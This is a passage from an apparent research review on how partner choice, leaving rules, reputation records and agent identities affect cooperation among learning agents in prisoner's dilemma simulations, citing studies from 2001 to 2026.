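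The option to leave also shortens the phases of defection. In a population where everyone defects, a mutant that defects and leaves earns the same as everyone else and can take over by chance. Leavers can then invade, because they lose nothing to the defectors by defecting in the first round, while two leavers that meet will both stay and start cooperating. This works even if partnerships are usually short. Without the option to leave, cooperation can also return by an indirect invasion, but only if partnerships last long enough for an agent to make up for what it loses by cooperating first. In simulations with d = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection faster on average when agents could leave.

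Two leavers can recognize each other because both stay, but this works only because the surrounding defectors leave. If Always-Defect agents also stay after the first round, each can exploit a leaver once before the leaver ends the partnership. In the model, agents also never make mistakes. An accidental defection would end a good partnership between leavers and send both through the opening phase again.

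### Returning under a new name

Records could make the opening phase unnecessary, but only if defectors cannot escape them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where anyone can return under a new name. They describe a woman who falsely claimed in an online support group to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After members exposed her, she moved on to other groups with new stories. In another case, a supposed 15-year-old girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

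In Friedman and Resnick's model, random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 2. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and new ones replace them. Everyone can see each name's full history. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This sustains full cooperation apart from mistakes, as long as players stay long enough on average. But when players can change names freely, a defector can return under a new one, and others will cooperate with it as they would with any newcomer.

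In theory, players could still trust newcomers if everyone agreed to defect forever once anyone defects. But then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help in a large population, where somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

A more robust solution is to have newcomers cooperate with established players in good standing, who may defect against them without damaging their own reputations. If a tenth of the players are replaced after each round, established players need to defect in about 58% of these encounters to make changing names unprofitable. The population then earns about 95% of what it would with full cooperation.

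Dues reduce the population's payoff less here than the opening phase did in the earlier example with b = 2, where the loss was 36%. The comparison is rough, because partnerships in that example last several rounds and nobody has a record, but two differences are clear. Friedman and Resnick's players incur dues when they take a new name, not each time they change partners. Dues also pass from one player to another. When an established player defects against a newcomer, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2, whereas mutual defection would earn them nothing.

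Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do significantly better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Newcomers must do sufficiently worse than established players, or players will gain by defecting and changing names. Honest newcomers do worse too, because other newcomers could be defectors using new names. They point to similar customs in online trading. People exchanging cards for the game Magic expected the trader without a reputation to send cards first, and eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping.

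A cash fee for each new name would let established players trust newcomers, and the money would not be wasted if the community shared it out. But a fee high enough to deter a rich defector could keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one name per community that they can never replace. A blind signature, an encryption method, would let an intermediary certify that a person has received only one such name without learning which name it is. Players could then cooperate with newcomers who have a certified name and distrust anyone without one. Similarly, the unique identifiers that Hammond and colleagues propose for software agents would sustain reputations only if an agent with a bad record could not get another.

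Permanent names still do not deter a player who knows it is about to leave for good. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming players cannot foresee when they will leave. They mention a model by Tadelis in which departing players can privately sell their names, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations to the end. But such a market would also let a defector buy a good record.

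## Learning agents that may stay with a partner or leave

The agents in the models of leaving covered so far followed fixed strategies. A learning agent has to discover from its own rewards when to leave a partner. Paolo Turrini and colleagues at the University of Warwick have studied such agents in a series of papers since 2024. In their early experiments, agents could see how a new partner had last behaved. In a later one they could not, so a defector could again leave and find a new partner that did not know it had defected.

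### Learning when to leave

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, put 20 Q-learners into random pairs and had them play 20 rounds per episode. At the start of each round, every agent sees its partner's last move and decides whether to stay. If either partner leaves, both enter a pool of agents that the program pairs at random. Every agent then sees its current partner's last move, even if that move was against another agent, and cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, so the temptation to defect is twice as large as in the 2019 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues.

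An agent has four possible rules for leaving: always stay, always switch, leave defectors and stay with cooperators (Out-for-Tat), or leave cooperators and stay with defectors (the reverse of Out-for-Tat). The name Out-for-Tat appears in the title of Hayashi (1993), *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT*, which extended the study of the prisoner's dilemma from isolated pairs to networks of players.

The closer an agent's estimates for two actions are, the more often it explores by choosing the one with the lower estimate. An agent that expects 2 points more from cooperating than from defecting still defects about 12% of the time.

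Over 20 runs, agents typically learned to defect within 500 episodes, as they did in a control with random matching. By episode 3,000, some had learned that staying with a partner could benefit them. Out-for-Tat and always staying then became the dominant rules, and mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection at about episode 20,000. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated at episode 100,000, and about 85% did when Leung and Turrini ran the simulations twice as long. Results were similar with populations of 40 and 60.

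Agents learned Out-for-Tat, the rule of staying with partners who cooperate and leaving those who defect, before they learned to cooperate. The rule is easy to learn because it benefits both cooperators and defectors. Both gain from keeping a cooperative partner, whether they cooperate with that partner or exploit it again, and both lose little by leaving a defector. Once many agents followed the rule, defectors could no longer exploit the same partner for long and cooperators who met stayed together, so cooperating became more profitable.

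Nearly half of the agents ended up combining Out-for-Tat with either Tit-for-Tat or Always-Cooperate. Tit-for-Tat complements Out-for-Tat because it also applies to new partners. A hit-and-run defector takes 5 points and leaves, but its next partner sees the defection, and if that partner plays Tit-for-Tat, the defector earns only 1. Tit-for-Tat still penalizes punishers, since two Tit-for-Tat agents that have both just punished defectors will defect against each other. A partner that always cooperates lets such an agent clear its record, which may help explain why the two strategies coexisted.

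The share of agents changing partners each round fell to about 20%, and by then defectors made most of the decisions to leave. In one run, only two of the 20 agents still preferred to defect at episode 100,000, so some of the remaining defection probably came from exploration.

When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat on every pair, mutual cooperation grew faster than when agents had to discover the rule, but the final level was similar, at just over 80%. They warn that the results might not hold if agents explored at a fixed rate, because random moves would keep breaking up good partnerships.

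### Loyalty on a network

In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) linked 1,000 agents in a network, with an average of 30 neighbors each. An agent either cooperates with all its neighbors or defects against all of them. It uses Q-learning only to decide which links to keep, and switches between cooperating and defecting by copying neighbors, preferably those with higher total payoffs. In the hardest version of the game, an agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator, and −1 for being exploited.

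From time to time, the program picks a link, and either agent may cut it. One of the two, chosen at random, then gets a link to a random member of the population, while the other earns nothing from that decision. Defection took over when the network was fixed, but everyone came to cooperate when agents reviewed their links often enough relative to how often they copied each other. Agents with more neighbors needed more frequent reviews, because cooperators took longer to cut their links to all the defectors around them.

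Agents learned only two rules in this game: Out-for-Tat and always staying, which Leung and colleagues call loyalty. Over 90% of agents adopted Out-for-Tat early on, whether or not cooperation later spread. Almost all the others adopted Out-for-Tat too when cooperation spread, but some agents went back to always staying when it failed.

The payoffs help explain this. Let q be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator linked to a defector earns −1 if it keeps the link. If it cuts the link, it has a 50% chance of finding a new partner, worth 2q − 1 on average. Its expected payoff from leaving is therefore q − 0.5, which is always better than −1. A defector linked to another defector earns 0 by staying and expects q by leaving, so it gains little from leaving when cooperators are rare. If only 5% of the population cooperates, the gain is 0.05 points, too small for a learner with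 noisy estimates to detect reliably.

Loyalty protects defectors because each partner that stays adds to a defector's total payoff, which leads neighbors to copy it. Leung and colleagues therefore describe loyalty as the main bottleneck to full cooperation. But in their simulations, agents returned to loyalty after cooperation had started to fail, so loyalty seems to be a result of defection as well as a cause. They conclude that the leaving rule and cooperation develop together, and that neither alone causes the other.

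When Leung and colleagues imposed Out-for-Tat, cooperation spread with less frequent reviews than when agents had to learn the rule, and the difference grew with the number of neighbors. With very frequent reviews, however, imposing the rule lowered cooperation. It shut defectors out so completely that they ended up in isolated pairs. Each defector had only one link, which the program did not let it cut, so it could copy only another defector.

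Slow copying helped cooperators, because defectors have the highest payoffs early on, before their partners leave. A follow-up, *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025), had agents learn both how to play and whom to link to, and reports full cooperation there too.

### Strangers without a record

In both 2024 experiments, agents could tell whether a new partner had been defecting. Russell and colleagues removed this information in *Defection at First Sight*, again using 20 agents, 20 rounds per episode, payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and 20 runs. An agent now knows nothing about a new partner when they play their first round. Each then sees what the other did and decides whether to stay. Agents keep separate estimates for the first round with a partner and for all later rounds, so they can treat strangers and familiar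 partners differently.

Cooperation still emerged, but only after a long time:

| Episodes | First round with a partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, then to stay or follow reverse Out-for-Tat | Most agents still switch partners |
| 100–10,000 | Little change | Defection grows; agents switch or follow Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000–100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the main leaving rule |
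| 100,000–1 million | Little change | Always-Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat replace Always-Defect |
| After 1 million | Most agents defect, then stay | Agents mostly play Always-Cooperate or Tit-for-Tat, and stay or follow Out-for-Tat |

Cooperation among the 2026 agents reached 75% at about episode 5 million and stayed near that level. With random matching, agents again quickly learned to defect. The 2024 agents, who could see a new partner's last move, reached about 85% cooperation within 200,000 episodes. The speeds are only roughly comparable because the 2026 agents also updated their estimates differently, using the rewards they actually earned over the rest of the episode.

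Agents learned to defect against strangers because a stranger's first move cannot depend on an agent's past behavior. Once most agents did this, leaving a partner meant facing another opening defection, while staying gave the pair a chance to do better. The agents therefore developed a trust-building phase on their own.

When two agents both defect in the first round, one of them has to cooperate despite the other's defection before they can establish cooperation. Two Tit-for-Tat agents keep copying each other's defection until one happens to cooperate at random. Two Always-Cooperate agents start cooperating in the second round. Cooperating in that round also exposes them to exploitation, but if they follow Out-for-Tat, a defector can exploit them only once before they leave.

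### The exploiters' rule

Early in training, many agents combined defecting against strangers with reverse Out-for-Tat. If the stranger cooperated, the agent earned 5 points and left. It avoided retaliation, and its next partner could not know what it had done. If the stranger defected, the agent stayed, since a replacement would probably defect too. This is a form of hit-and-run defection in which the agent leaves only after exploiting a cooperator.

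Reverse Out-for-Tat depends on agents that still trust strangers, but those agents learn not to, because a cooperator earns 0 each time it meets such an exploiter and must then start again with somebody new. Once nearly everyone defects at first meeting, exploiters find nobody to exploit in the first round and almost always stay, as agents with the Always-Stay rule do. The two rules then earn nearly the same rewards, so Reverse Out-for-Tat partly survived at first meetings, where nearly 70% of agents defected and followed one of these two rules. If some agents went back to trusting strangers, the remaining exploiters would take advantage of them.

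By episode 100,000, agents had stopped using reverse Out-for-Tat in later rounds. An agent that follows it in those rounds leaves a partner who cooperates for a stranger who will probably defect, and stays with a partner who keeps defecting. Both mistakes hurt the agent more as lasting cooperation becomes more common.

A more patient exploiter could wait through the opening round, defect against a cooperating partner in the second, and then leave. It would earn 1 and then 5, an average of 3 points a round, which is the same as a settled cooperator earns. So in theory, one opening defection is not quite enough to deter it. But if one in ten new partners also defected in the second round, the exploiter's average would fall to 2.8. Tit-for-Tat partners would defect in that round because they copy the opening defection. Russell and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their agents keep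 cooperating after a single opening defection: the population is varied, so an agent that leaves may get a worse partner as well as having to repeat the opening.

They then let agents distinguish three stages: the first round, the second round and all later ones. Cooperation became the most common outcome again but reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Most agents now defected in the first two rounds and cooperated from the third. Two rounds of defection at the start of each new partnership directly lower the cooperation rate. Russell and colleagues also suggest that a greater variety of strategies and frequent changes of partner made it harder for agents to learn which strategies did well in the long run. They did not vary the learning settings enough to rule out that agents with three stages could eventually reach 75% too.

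Two opening defections are also the minimum in Russell and colleagues' model of restarted sequences. If sequences can distinguish only three stages and agents are very patient, the only stable outcomes are that everyone always defects or that everyone defects twice and then cooperates. A population ends in constant defection only if it starts with more than twice as many agents that always defect as agents that defect twice and then cooperate.

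The model can also include partnerships that restart by accident. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can still be stable if accidents interrupt fewer than half of the rounds in which partners agree, the agents are very patient, and the opening is long enough. Everyone goes through the opening again after each accident.

### Why cooperation needs a varied population

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell and colleagues explain mathematically how a leaving rule can reward cooperation. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses with every partner. It learns by policy gradient, which adjusts this probability directly, without estimating the value of each action. After an episode, the agent raises the probability of each move it played in proportion to the reward that followed. A partner's cooperation is worth b points,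 and defecting earns c points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The 2019 experiment used these payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1.

Suppose an agent plays two rounds, and a pair stays together only if both cooperated. If the agent defects in the first round, it gets a new partner from the whole population, who cooperates with the average probability μ. If it cooperates, it keeps a partner who also cooperated and replaces one who defected. Partners who cooperated are more cooperative than average, so the agent can expect a better partner in the second round. If y is the first partner's probability of cooperating, the expected probability for the second round is:

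average of [y × y + (1 − y) × μ] = μ + V

Here V is the variance of y, which measures how much the agents differ in how often they cooperate. It is the average squared distance from μ. Cooperating in the first round is therefore worth b × V points in the second. It costs c points, and cooperating in the second round costs another c, with no later round in which to earn it back. Over both rounds, the advantage of cooperating is:

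b × V − 2c

If a group has five cooperative agents, which cooperate 90% of the time, and five uncooperative ones, which cooperate 10% of the time, an agent that cooperates has a 45% chance of keeping a cooperative partner and a 5% chance of keeping an uncooperative one that happened to cooperate. Otherwise it gets a new partner, who is equally likely to be of either type. Its second-round partner is therefore cooperative 70% of the time and cooperates with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the agent had defected, this probability would have been 0.50. The difference of 0.16 equals the variance of the agents' cooperation rates. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values Russell and colleagues used in their simulations, it is worth 0.48 points, more than the 0.20 the agent loses by cooperating.

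The same calculation for other populations gives:

| How often the ten agents cooperate | Variance | Chance that the second partner cooperates, after cooperating | Same chance, after defecting | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Five 70%, five 30% | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Five 90%, five 10% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| All 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

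The first three populations cooperate equally often on average, but agents benefit from cooperating only in the most varied one. Even agents that all cooperate 90% of the time will learn to defect, because they are alike.

More rounds make cooperation easier to sustain. Russell and colleagues proved that if cooperating is worthwhile over two rounds, it is also worthwhile over any larger number. In the population with agents at 70% and 30%, cooperating gains an agent 0.12 points and loses it 0.10 in every round except the last. The last round brings only the loss because no round follows it, but seven rounds are enough to make up for it.

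The payoffs in these simulations are unusually favorable to cooperation, since a partner's cooperation (b) is worth 30 times what an agent gains by defecting (c). The variance cannot exceed 0.25, so over two rounds b must be more than eight times c. With the payoffs of the 2019 experiment, b is only three times c, so two rounds are too few however varied the population is. In the earlier example with those payoffs, cooperators only overtook defectors in the sixth round.

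As agents become more cooperative, they also eventually become more alike, which shrinks the advantage of cooperating. Russell and colleagues proved that in the two-round case, the average change in cooperativeness reaches zero when b × V has fallen to 2c, before everyone cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, this happens at a variance of about 0.067, when some agents are still much less cooperative than others.

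Their paper also covers a reverse Out-for-Tat rule, but applies it to pairs, so two agents stay together only if both defected. Over two rounds, this rewards cooperation exactly as much as Out-for-Tat does. In the population with agents at 90% and 10%, an agent that defects may have to stay with another defector, so its second partner cooperates with a probability of only 0.34. If it cooperates, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with a probability of 0.50, so the difference is again 0.16. The reverse rule helps agents exploit strangers and escape when they choose it individually, but it keeps defectors together when everyone has to follow it.

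### How the learning rate creates variety

The Q-learners in the experiments came to cooperate even though they all started out alike, which is puzzling if cooperation can only start in a varied population. Russell and colleagues explain this by the randomness of learning, which can make identical agents differ. Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability 0.5 and play a single round with a partner who cooperates. One happens to cooperate and earns 3 points, while the other happens to defect and earns 3.1. Both are well rewarded, so each becomes more likely to repeat its action. With a learning rate of 0.01, their probabilities of cooperating move to about 0.508 and 0.492.

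With a learning rate of 0.001, each step is a tenth as large. Ten times as many steps cover the same distance if they all go in the same direction, but random steps partly cancel out, so the resulting variance is only about a tenth as large. The agents then stay close together and follow the average trend, which in a uniform population leads to defection.

Simulations with 1,000 agents confirmed this effect. When all agents started at 0.5 and followed Out-for-Tat, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators. When they started at different values, the population split into a cooperative group and a defecting group under both Out-for-Tat and the reverse rule for pairs.

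However, a higher learning rate is not always better. Russell and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently varied population, average cooperation will rise at first if the learning rate is low enough. When the rate is high, agents learn in larger steps, and chance can outweigh the average trend. The equations also become less accurate at high learning rates, so they are less useful for judging how far the rate can be raised to increase variety.

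In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) modelled agents that move toward the strategies of their neighbors, especially those with higher payoffs, while links between cooperative agents grow stronger. Without random changes in strategy, this imitation led all agents to cooperate equally often, although in simulations they cooperated more than they would have with equally strong links. With random changes, the agents no longer became identical, and in numerical solutions the population could settle into stable cooperation.

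## What agents know about each other, and whom the knowledge helps

Agents that could see a new partner's last move learned to cooperate far sooner than agents that knew nothing about their new partners. Outside simulations, many interactions have few witnesses, so it matters how much agents need to know about each other to cooperate. It also matters who uses this knowledge, because defectors looking for victims consult the same records as cooperators looking for partners.

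Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether more information helps agents cooperate. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found that agents who knew only their own dealings mostly exploited each other, and that a little shared information was enough to make them cooperate. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) found that cooperation fell when agents also knew each partner's identity.

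### One witness per game

Leung and colleagues kept the payoffs and the matching rule of the 2019 experiment but changed what the agents remember. In the private version, an agent remembers only the last move each other agent made against it, and it uses this memory to pick partners and to decide how to play.

Exploitation was the most common outcome from about episode 5,000 onward. Some agents learned to cooperate, which does not happen under random matching, but they remained a minority.

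The researchers then let agents use the public record part of the time. When they used it 30% of the time, mutual cooperation settled at around 85%. More frequent use mainly made cooperation spread faster, and when agents used the record 80% of the time, the results matched those with fully public records.

In the main experiment, one randomly chosen agent watches each game and remembers both players' moves. No agent has access to a public record. Across 20 simulations with 30 agents, exploitation remained slightly more common than mutual cooperation until about episode 12,500. Tit-for-Tat then spread, and from about episode 17,000 more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

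Agents get very little information about each other. In an average round, an agent plays two games, one that it starts and one that another agent starts, and each game is observed by one of the 28 agents not playing in it. An outsider therefore sees a particular agent play about once every 14 rounds, so much of what agents remember is out of date. In a population of 50, the interval grew to about 24 rounds and cooperation dropped to about 85%. Adding a second observer per game in that population cut the interval to 12 rounds, and cooperation rose above 90% again.

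### Letting both partners learn from a game

Leung and colleagues also changed how agents learn whom to pick. In the 2019 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, only the agent that picked its partner updated its selection network afterwards. The chosen agent could adjust how it played, but it learned nothing from that game about whom to pick. In the new version, both agents update their selection networks.

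If A picks B and both cooperate, B also becomes more likely to pick A, and the two can become regular partners who seek each other out. If A defects, B learns that A is a poor choice without having to pick A first. Agents that others often pick get the most extra experience, and they are mainly cooperators.

This change raised mutual cooperation from below 20% to above 40% when agents had only their private memories. The gain was limited because B still cannot refuse A, and other agents don't learn about B's bad experience. The observer experiment also includes the mutual update, so its 90% is not due to the witnesses alone.

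### What a private memory tells a defector

Leung and colleagues attribute the failure of private experience to the agents' caution. Agents that know little about the others keep returning to partners they have already met, and do badly when one of those partners changes its strategy. The agents picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode with private memories and 4.26 with observers.

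Private memories also give other agents no warning. In a population of 30, a defector can cheat each of the other 29 agents once before every potential partner has had a bad experience with it. Until then, it has the advantage of a hit-and-run defector. This fits the researchers' finding that direct experience is especially inadequate in large populations.

Private memory also seems to create a problem in this design, because a defector can use it to identify agents that retaliate. Suppose a defector plays twice with X, which always cooperates, and twice with Y, which plays Tit-for-Tat. Y cooperates the first time and defects the second. The defector now remembers X as a cooperator and Y as a defector, so it goes back to X. A public record of last moves would usually hide this difference, because Y goes on to cooperate with other agents, and that replaces the defection on its record.

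In the 2019 study, defecting was unprofitable partly because defectors didn't know which partners would retaliate. A defector that remembers its own past games can find agents like X, which don't retaliate, and earn 4 points every time. If it also observes other agents' games, it has more trouble telling which partners it can exploit, because it sometimes sees Y, which does retaliate, cooperate with somebody else and picks Y again.

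The selection data fit this explanation. With private memories, the number of different agents that picked an average Always-Cooperate agent in an episode rose to 18 and then settled at about 9, in a population of mostly defectors. With observers, that number started at about 10 and fell to 4, while Tit-for-Tat agents were much more popular than with private memories. But Always-Cooperate agents also became scarce in the private version, which would have concentrated visits on the remaining ones anyway.

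Private memories should help cooperators in one way. When an agent punishes a defector, only the defector remembers it, so the agent keeps its good reputation with everyone else, which it would have lost in the 2019 work. Cooperation still failed, so the loss of reputation from punishing seems to be a smaller obstacle than the lack of warnings about defectors.

### Adding the partner's identity

Son and colleagues instead started with public records and added the agents' identities. In half of the versions of their experiment, the 32 agents see each partner's number as well as each other's last one, five or ten moves. The number is written as five binary digits, so agent 13 appears as 01101. An agent's selection network and playing network both receive this information. The researchers ran each version 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

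Cooperation spread in all the versions without identities. With identities and one visible move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% early on, then fell to about 20% and kept slowly declining, while exploitation and mutual defection grew. Mutual cooperation averaged below 30% over the last 100 rounds. With identities and five or ten visible moves, it recovered to above 50% and was no longer clearly different from the versions without identities, though twenty runs per version may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

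Seeing identities helps defectors find agents they can exploit. Suppose again that X always cooperates and Y plays Tit-for-Tat. If both have just cooperated, a defector that sees only their last moves cannot tell them apart. If it also sees who they are, its selection network can learn that X is profitable and Y is not, whatever each of them did last. The defector then picks X and avoids Y, so Y's willingness to retaliate no longer deters it. Other defectors learn the same thing, and they converge on the agents that never retaliate.

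X could protect itself by learning to retaliate, but knowing its partners' identities makes this harder too. Without identities, X only needs to learn to defect against anyone who defected last time. It can learn this from one defector and apply it to all the others. When X's playing network also sees who the partner is, X may learn a separate response to each partner. The defector's task is easier because few agents pick it, so it mostly plays games it starts itself and only has to learn to defect against X. X has to learn to defect against each of its exploiters while still cooperating with its good partners.

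Son and colleagues see this unequal burden of learning as the main reason cooperation failed. Counting the lessons each agent must learn overstates the inequality somewhat, because if five defectors pick X in every round, X also gets five games per round to learn from. The burden is heavier when defectors switch partners, because once X has learned to retaliate against one of them, that defector can pick another Always-Cooperate agent that has learned nothing about it.

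When agents can identify each other, longer histories help the victims of defectors. If the networks can see five or ten of a partner's moves, they rely less on its identity, and a response learned against one defector carries over to others that behave similarly. Agents also spread their choices over more partners. Without identities, longer histories also helped defectors find victims, which delayed cooperation. Identities already give defectors most of that help, so when they are visible, victims learn more from a longer history than defectors do.

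### Who gains from telling agents apart

A cooperator earns 3 points with either X or Y, so it gains nothing from being able to tell them apart. A defector earns 4 points with X and 1 with Y, so if both types are equally common, being able to tell them apart raises its average from 2.5 to 4.

Knowing who defects can help cooperators without helping defectors. Suppose half of the possible partners always defect and the rest play Tit-for-Tat. An agent that cooperates with a random partner averages 1.5 points, and avoiding the defectors raises this to 3. A known defector earns 1 point from either type, so it gains nothing from the knowledge. If the rest always cooperated instead, the defector would also gain 1.5 points. So records of who has defected favor cooperators only if enough of the agents with good records retaliate.

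The two experiments give agents different information, which largely reconciles their results. In Leung and colleagues' experiment, observers spread news of defections, which cooperators need, but reveal little about how an agent responds to being cheated. In the other experiment, agents can identify each other. This does little to help cooperators avoid defectors, because they can usually recognize a defector by its last move, but it lets defectors learn which agents retaliate.

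However, agents in the observer experiment could also tell each other apart to some extent. As in 2019, each agent has a fixed place in the list of moves that their selection networks receive. What the agents lack is any knowledge of the partner's identity while they play:

| Experiment | Known when picking a partner | Known when playing | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Last move of each agent, identity by place in the list | Partner's last move | Large majority of games |
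| Leung and colleagues, private memory | Last move of each agent against oneself, identity by place in the list | Partner's last move against oneself | Below 20%, or above 40% if both partners update |
| Leung and colleagues, one observer | Last move experienced or witnessed, identity by place in the list | Partner's last move experienced or witnessed | Above 90% |
| Son and colleagues, one move and identity | Last move and identity | Last move and identity | Below 30% |
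| Son and colleagues, five or ten moves and identity | Longer history and identity | Longer history and identity | Above 50% |

Cooperation became the norm in two cases where agents could learn to pick particular victims but had to use the same rule against every partner. Letting defectors choose their victims may therefore only delay cooperation, as long as victims that learn to retaliate do so against everyone who defects. If so, identities hurt cooperation mostly through the playing network, by making retaliation harder to learn.

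In both experiments, cooperation was also lowest when agents kept picking the same few partners. But when Son and colleagues removed partner choice and had agents meet random neighbors on a network, agents with fewer neighbors cooperated more, so having few partners is not harmful in itself. In randomly wired networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, nearly all agents usually ended up defecting. On a sparse network, an agent keeps meeting the same neighbors, so how it treats them affects how they treat it later. With partner choice, many defectors can instead pick the same cooperator, who has to deal with all of them.

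### When nobody can pick a victim

Making players identifiable can raise cooperation when defectors can't single out a partner. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play a video game in groups of five. Players earned points by picking apples, which grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. In one condition, each player had a distinct color and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, players looked alike and saw only their own contribution. When players were identifiable, groups took turns at the river, cleaned significantly more, and earned more.

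A clean river benefits the whole group, so a free rider cannot single out a generous player to exploit. The experiment also provided identities and contribution records together, so it does not show how much effect either would have had alone.

Learning agents showed the same difference between the two conditions, but they were not purely selfish. Hughes and colleagues penalized them for contributing less than the group average and, about fifteen times less heavily, for contributing more. The agents therefore had a reason to keep a good record even if nobody rewarded them for it.

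In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) similarly made each agent's reputation part of its reward. Agents form opinions of those they observe and average them with the opinions of others within a set distance, which can range from zero to the whole population. In one of the two games, a prisoner's dilemma, the program draws new groups at random each round. Spreading reputations encouraged cooperation there too, though defectors could not use them to pick their victims.

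Shared opinions can mislead cooperators even when agents don't choose their partners. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that follow fixed rules for combining their own experience of a partner with others' opinions of that partner. Some listen only to friends, meaning those who have cooperated with them. Others also use the opinions of enemies, and treat an enemy's enemy as a friend.

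The second rule is dangerous because defectors dislike each other. If a defector has cheated an agent and dislikes a second defector, the agent concludes that the second one deserves cooperation. Agents with this rule died out when they put others' opinions ahead of their own experience, but they drove out the defectors when they put their own experience first. Agents that listened only to friends survived in both cases, but they cooperated widely with each other only if they would act on either a good experience of their own or a friend's recommendation.

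Private experience was therefore a better defense in this model than in the experiment by Leung and colleagues, although it still limited how far cooperation spread. The observers in that experiment had an advantage over Cavaliere's agents because they saw the moves themselves and did not have to decide whose opinion to believe.

### Other differences between the two experiments

Within each experiment, the researchers changed only the information, so other features of the design cannot explain the drop that identities caused or the rise that observers caused. Other differences between the two experiments could still affect whether identities would do the same damage in the observer experiment. Population size probably isn't one that matters, since one experiment had 30 agents and the other had 32.

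The payoffs matter more. In the observer experiment, an agent gains three times as many points from its partner's cooperation as it gives up by cooperating. Son and colleagues raised this ratio to five, which should have made cooperation easier. But they also shifted the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 0.2, mutual defection −0.2, exploiting a cooperator 0.3 and being exploited −0.3. A cooperator therefore loses points whenever a defector picks it, even if it retaliates. Under the 2019 payoffs, retaliating would have earned it 1 point. So a good record does a cooperator more harm here if it attracts defectors.

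The learning methods differ as well. Agents in the observer experiment store four estimates for playing, one for each combination of the partner's remembered move and their own next move, and none of these depends on who the partner is. The playing networks in the other experiment have two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and receive partners' identities as binary codes. The codes for agents 12 and 13 differ in only one digit, so what a network learns about one may also affect how it plays against the other. Presenting identities differently might make it easier both to target victims and to recognize exploiters.

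Son and colleagues also trained each agent's selection network only on games that the agent had started. They did not use the mutual update, which more than doubled cooperation under private memories. Their agents made 5% of their moves in the game at random, compared with 1% in the main observer experiment. When Leung and colleagues raised their rate to 5%, mutual cooperation stayed below 80% and more agents became unconditional cooperators, which gives defectors more agents to exploit.

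### An experiment that would decide

The most useful test would separate the two effects of identity. Son and colleagues have published their code, so this would take only four versions with one visible move: identities for neither network, for the selection network only, for the playing network only, and for both. If cooperation fails when only the selection network receives identities, choosing victims is enough to prevent it. If it fails when only the playing network receives them, the main problem is that victims have to learn about each exploiter separately. If it fails only when both receive them, defectors need both advantages to prevent cooperation.

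A new experiment would connect the two existing ones by running the same four versions with private memories, with one observer per game and with public records. All the runs would need the same payoffs, exploration rate and update rule. Repeating them with the 2019 payoffs would show how much the results depend on the payoff lost to unwanted visits.

A smaller test could measure how much each kind of information helps a defector. Half of the population would play Always-Cooperate and half Tit-for-Tat, and one added agent would always defect and learn only whom to pick. With a public record of one move, the defector should average about 2.5 points in the games it starts. With private memories or identities, it should approach 4. Any kind of record that lets it average more than 3 makes exploitation score higher than mutual cooperation, even though half of its possible partners retaliate.

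## Rule-following cooperators who choose their exploiters

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) found cooperators who looked for defectors as partners, whereas in the previous experiments defectors looked for cooperators to exploit. These cooperators learn from a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated, not from the points they earn in the game. They avoid the penalty most reliably by picking partners who do not cooperate.

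### Rewards other than points

The researchers wanted to know how agents with different values affect each other's learning, since developers may build different principles into their AI systems. They used the partner selection model of Anastassacos and colleagues, with the same payoffs, exploration rates and single visible move, but changed what the agents were rewarded for.

The experiment used nine types of agent, of which one was selfish, four had prosocial rewards, and four had the opposite, antisocial rewards. Each of the nine populations had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of every other type. In every episode, each agent picked one partner and played one game with it. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and the researchers ran each population 20 times.

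Five of the rewards matter most here:

| Agent | Reward for one game | Gain from a partner who always cooperates over one who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | +3 |
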